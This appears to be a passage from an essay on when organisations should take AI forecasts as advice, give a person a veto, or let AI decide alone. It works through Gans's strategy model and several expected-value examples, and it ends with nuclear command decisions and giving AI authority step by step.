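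How much this matters depends on what the organisation must do after it gets the forecast. An airline that wants to know next month's fuel price loses little by buying a forecast. But if its directors are deciding whether to merge with a competitor, they will have to persuade staff, answer regulators and adjust the plan when something goes wrong, and they will do all of this better if they understand why they made their decision. Duke CE adds that people who stop making difficult decisions get worse at them, until the organisation can no longer overrule its machines.

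Machine forecasts could also lead people to deliberate more. Alexander points out that hiring human superforecasters takes weeks and can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so organisations do it only for a few very important questions. At $8 a forecast, a charity's trustees could test twenty versions of a plan in an afternoon and argue about the results. Much depends on whether they form their own estimates before seeing the machine's. Writing theirs down first would preserve most of what Harford values and show them where they disagree with the machine.

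Alexander expects businesses to ask AI forecasters how much money a new product will make, and political consultants to ask how an advertisement would change a candidate's chances. He is pessimistic about wider effects, because governments already adopt policies that hardly any expert supports, and adding an AI expert may not change that. When AI only gives advice, people remain free to decide, and they can ignore the advice for bad reasons.

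### Why a trusted adviser needs little authority

If people ignore good advice, one solution is to give the adviser more power. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, uses a mathematical model to work out when this would help. The model builds on Van den Steen's theory of strategy as the few choices that guide the rest. Each decision earns α if it suits the outside world, and γ for each other decision it fits.

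Suppose a carmaker has to choose what to sell and how to build it, and each choice earns α = 4 if it is right on its own and γ = 3 if it fits the other. Luxury cars suit its customers and mass production suits its costs, but the two don't fit together. If the sales manager and the factory manager each choose what looks best separately, the company earns 4 + 4 = 8. If the factory switches to small batches to match the luxury cars, the company earns 4 for the right product and 3 + 3 for the fit, or 10. A strategist who announces "luxury cars" can produce this gain without forecasting better than the managers, but only if the factory manager believes the company will stick to luxury cars.

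A strategist can therefore lead through announcements if people believe them, and needs the authority to give orders only if people doubt them. Gans assumes that AI will be most convincing where there are plenty of data, and concludes that it would need the least formal authority in the areas where it is best. This conclusion depends on the assumption, and Gans describes the paper as a thought experiment about a future AI. Still, it removes one of the main reasons for delegating decisions to AI, because people will mostly follow the advice of a system that has clearly earned their trust, even if it has no formal authority.

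If managers distrust an AI because it has no record with the kind of decision at hand, the case for letting it overrule them is doubtful, even though giving it authority appears most valuable where managers trust it least. Suppose the AI calculates that following its plan would earn a company an extra $10 million. If managers would follow such a plan 90% of the time without compulsion, giving the AI authority adds an expected $1 million. If they would follow it only 40% of the time, authority adds $6 million. But both amounts depend on the $10 million estimate, which is doubtful when the AI has no record with such decisions.

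### Comparing advice, a veto and full authority

Between advice and full delegation there is a third arrangement, in which the AI decides but a person can veto its decision. Each suits different conditions:

| | AI advises | AI decides, a person can veto | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Any, including losses that nobody could survive | Large but survivable losses | Losses that the organisation can easily absorb |
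| Reversibility | Can be used for irreversible choices | Needs enough time to stop the action | Needs a cheap way to undo the action |
| Feedback | Can help without a long record if people can check the reasoning | Needs enough cases to show whether vetoes help | Needs a long record of similar decisions |
| Accountability | Rests with the person who decides | Easily becomes unclear, so needs written rules | Rests with whoever granted the authority |

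A supermarket's nightly milk order meets every condition in the last column. Its decision to enter a new country meets none of them.

Whether a veto improves decisions depends on the cost of mistakes as well as on who makes more of them. Suppose 90% of an AI system's plans are good and earn $10 million each, while the rest are bad. A manager with a veto stops 40% of the bad plans but also 20% of the good ones, and a vetoed plan earns nothing. The manager is right about 76% of the plans, so approving everything would be right more often. The expected result per plan, in millions of dollars, is:

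| Loss from a bad plan | AI decides alone | Manager can veto |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +8.0 | +6.6 |
| 50 | +4.0 | +4.2 |
| 80 | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| 500 | −41.0 | −22.8 |

When a bad plan costs about as much as a good one earns, the veto does harm. This resembles the Kickstarter tournament, where combining the best investor's ranking with the best model's lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. When bad plans cost five or eight times as much as good ones earn, the veto helps, even though the manager is the less accurate judge. So the better forecaster should not always have the last word. When a bad plan costs $500 million, both arrangements lose money. The company should then use the AI only as an adviser and look for a plan it can try on a smaller scale.

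The example assumes that the company knows how often the AI is right. In the last row, letting the AI decide alone would be worthwhile only if fewer than about 2% of its plans were bad. To be 95% confident of this, the company would need to see about 150 comparable plans all succeed. A delivery company can collect that many routing decisions in a morning, but no company enters enough new countries to test an AI's expansion plans this way.

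Human executives don't have such a record either, so this calculation favours reversible plans whether a person or a machine is in charge. For the rarest and largest decisions, there are other reasons to prefer people. Boards know from long experience how human leaders tend to fail, and they can replace one without also replacing every competitor's adviser. Different leaders are also less likely than copies of one model to make the same mistake at the same time. These advantages would shrink if every leader relied on the same model for advice.

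Decisions to use nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because the stakes are unlimited, the effects are irreversible and there is almost no past use to learn from. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of these decisions. That commitment still allows AI to shape the assessments and options those people see. A president who has four minutes to decide and sees only one recommendation can formally reject it, but has little chance to judge whether to do so.

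Most strategic decisions are less extreme and can be divided. Duke CE suggests that a company entering a new market could leave tax, supply costs and demand estimates to AI, and keep a person accountable for judging how regulation, politics and customers' trust may change. Gans proposes extending an AI system's authority gradually as it proves effective. That seems sensible as long as the company tests the system under pressure as well as in quiet periods, and can still take the authority back. For example, a retailer that uses AI to choose sites for its new shops could have its managers choose one site in ten without help. The managers would stay in practice, and after a few years the company could compare the shops on their sites with those on sites chosen by AI.
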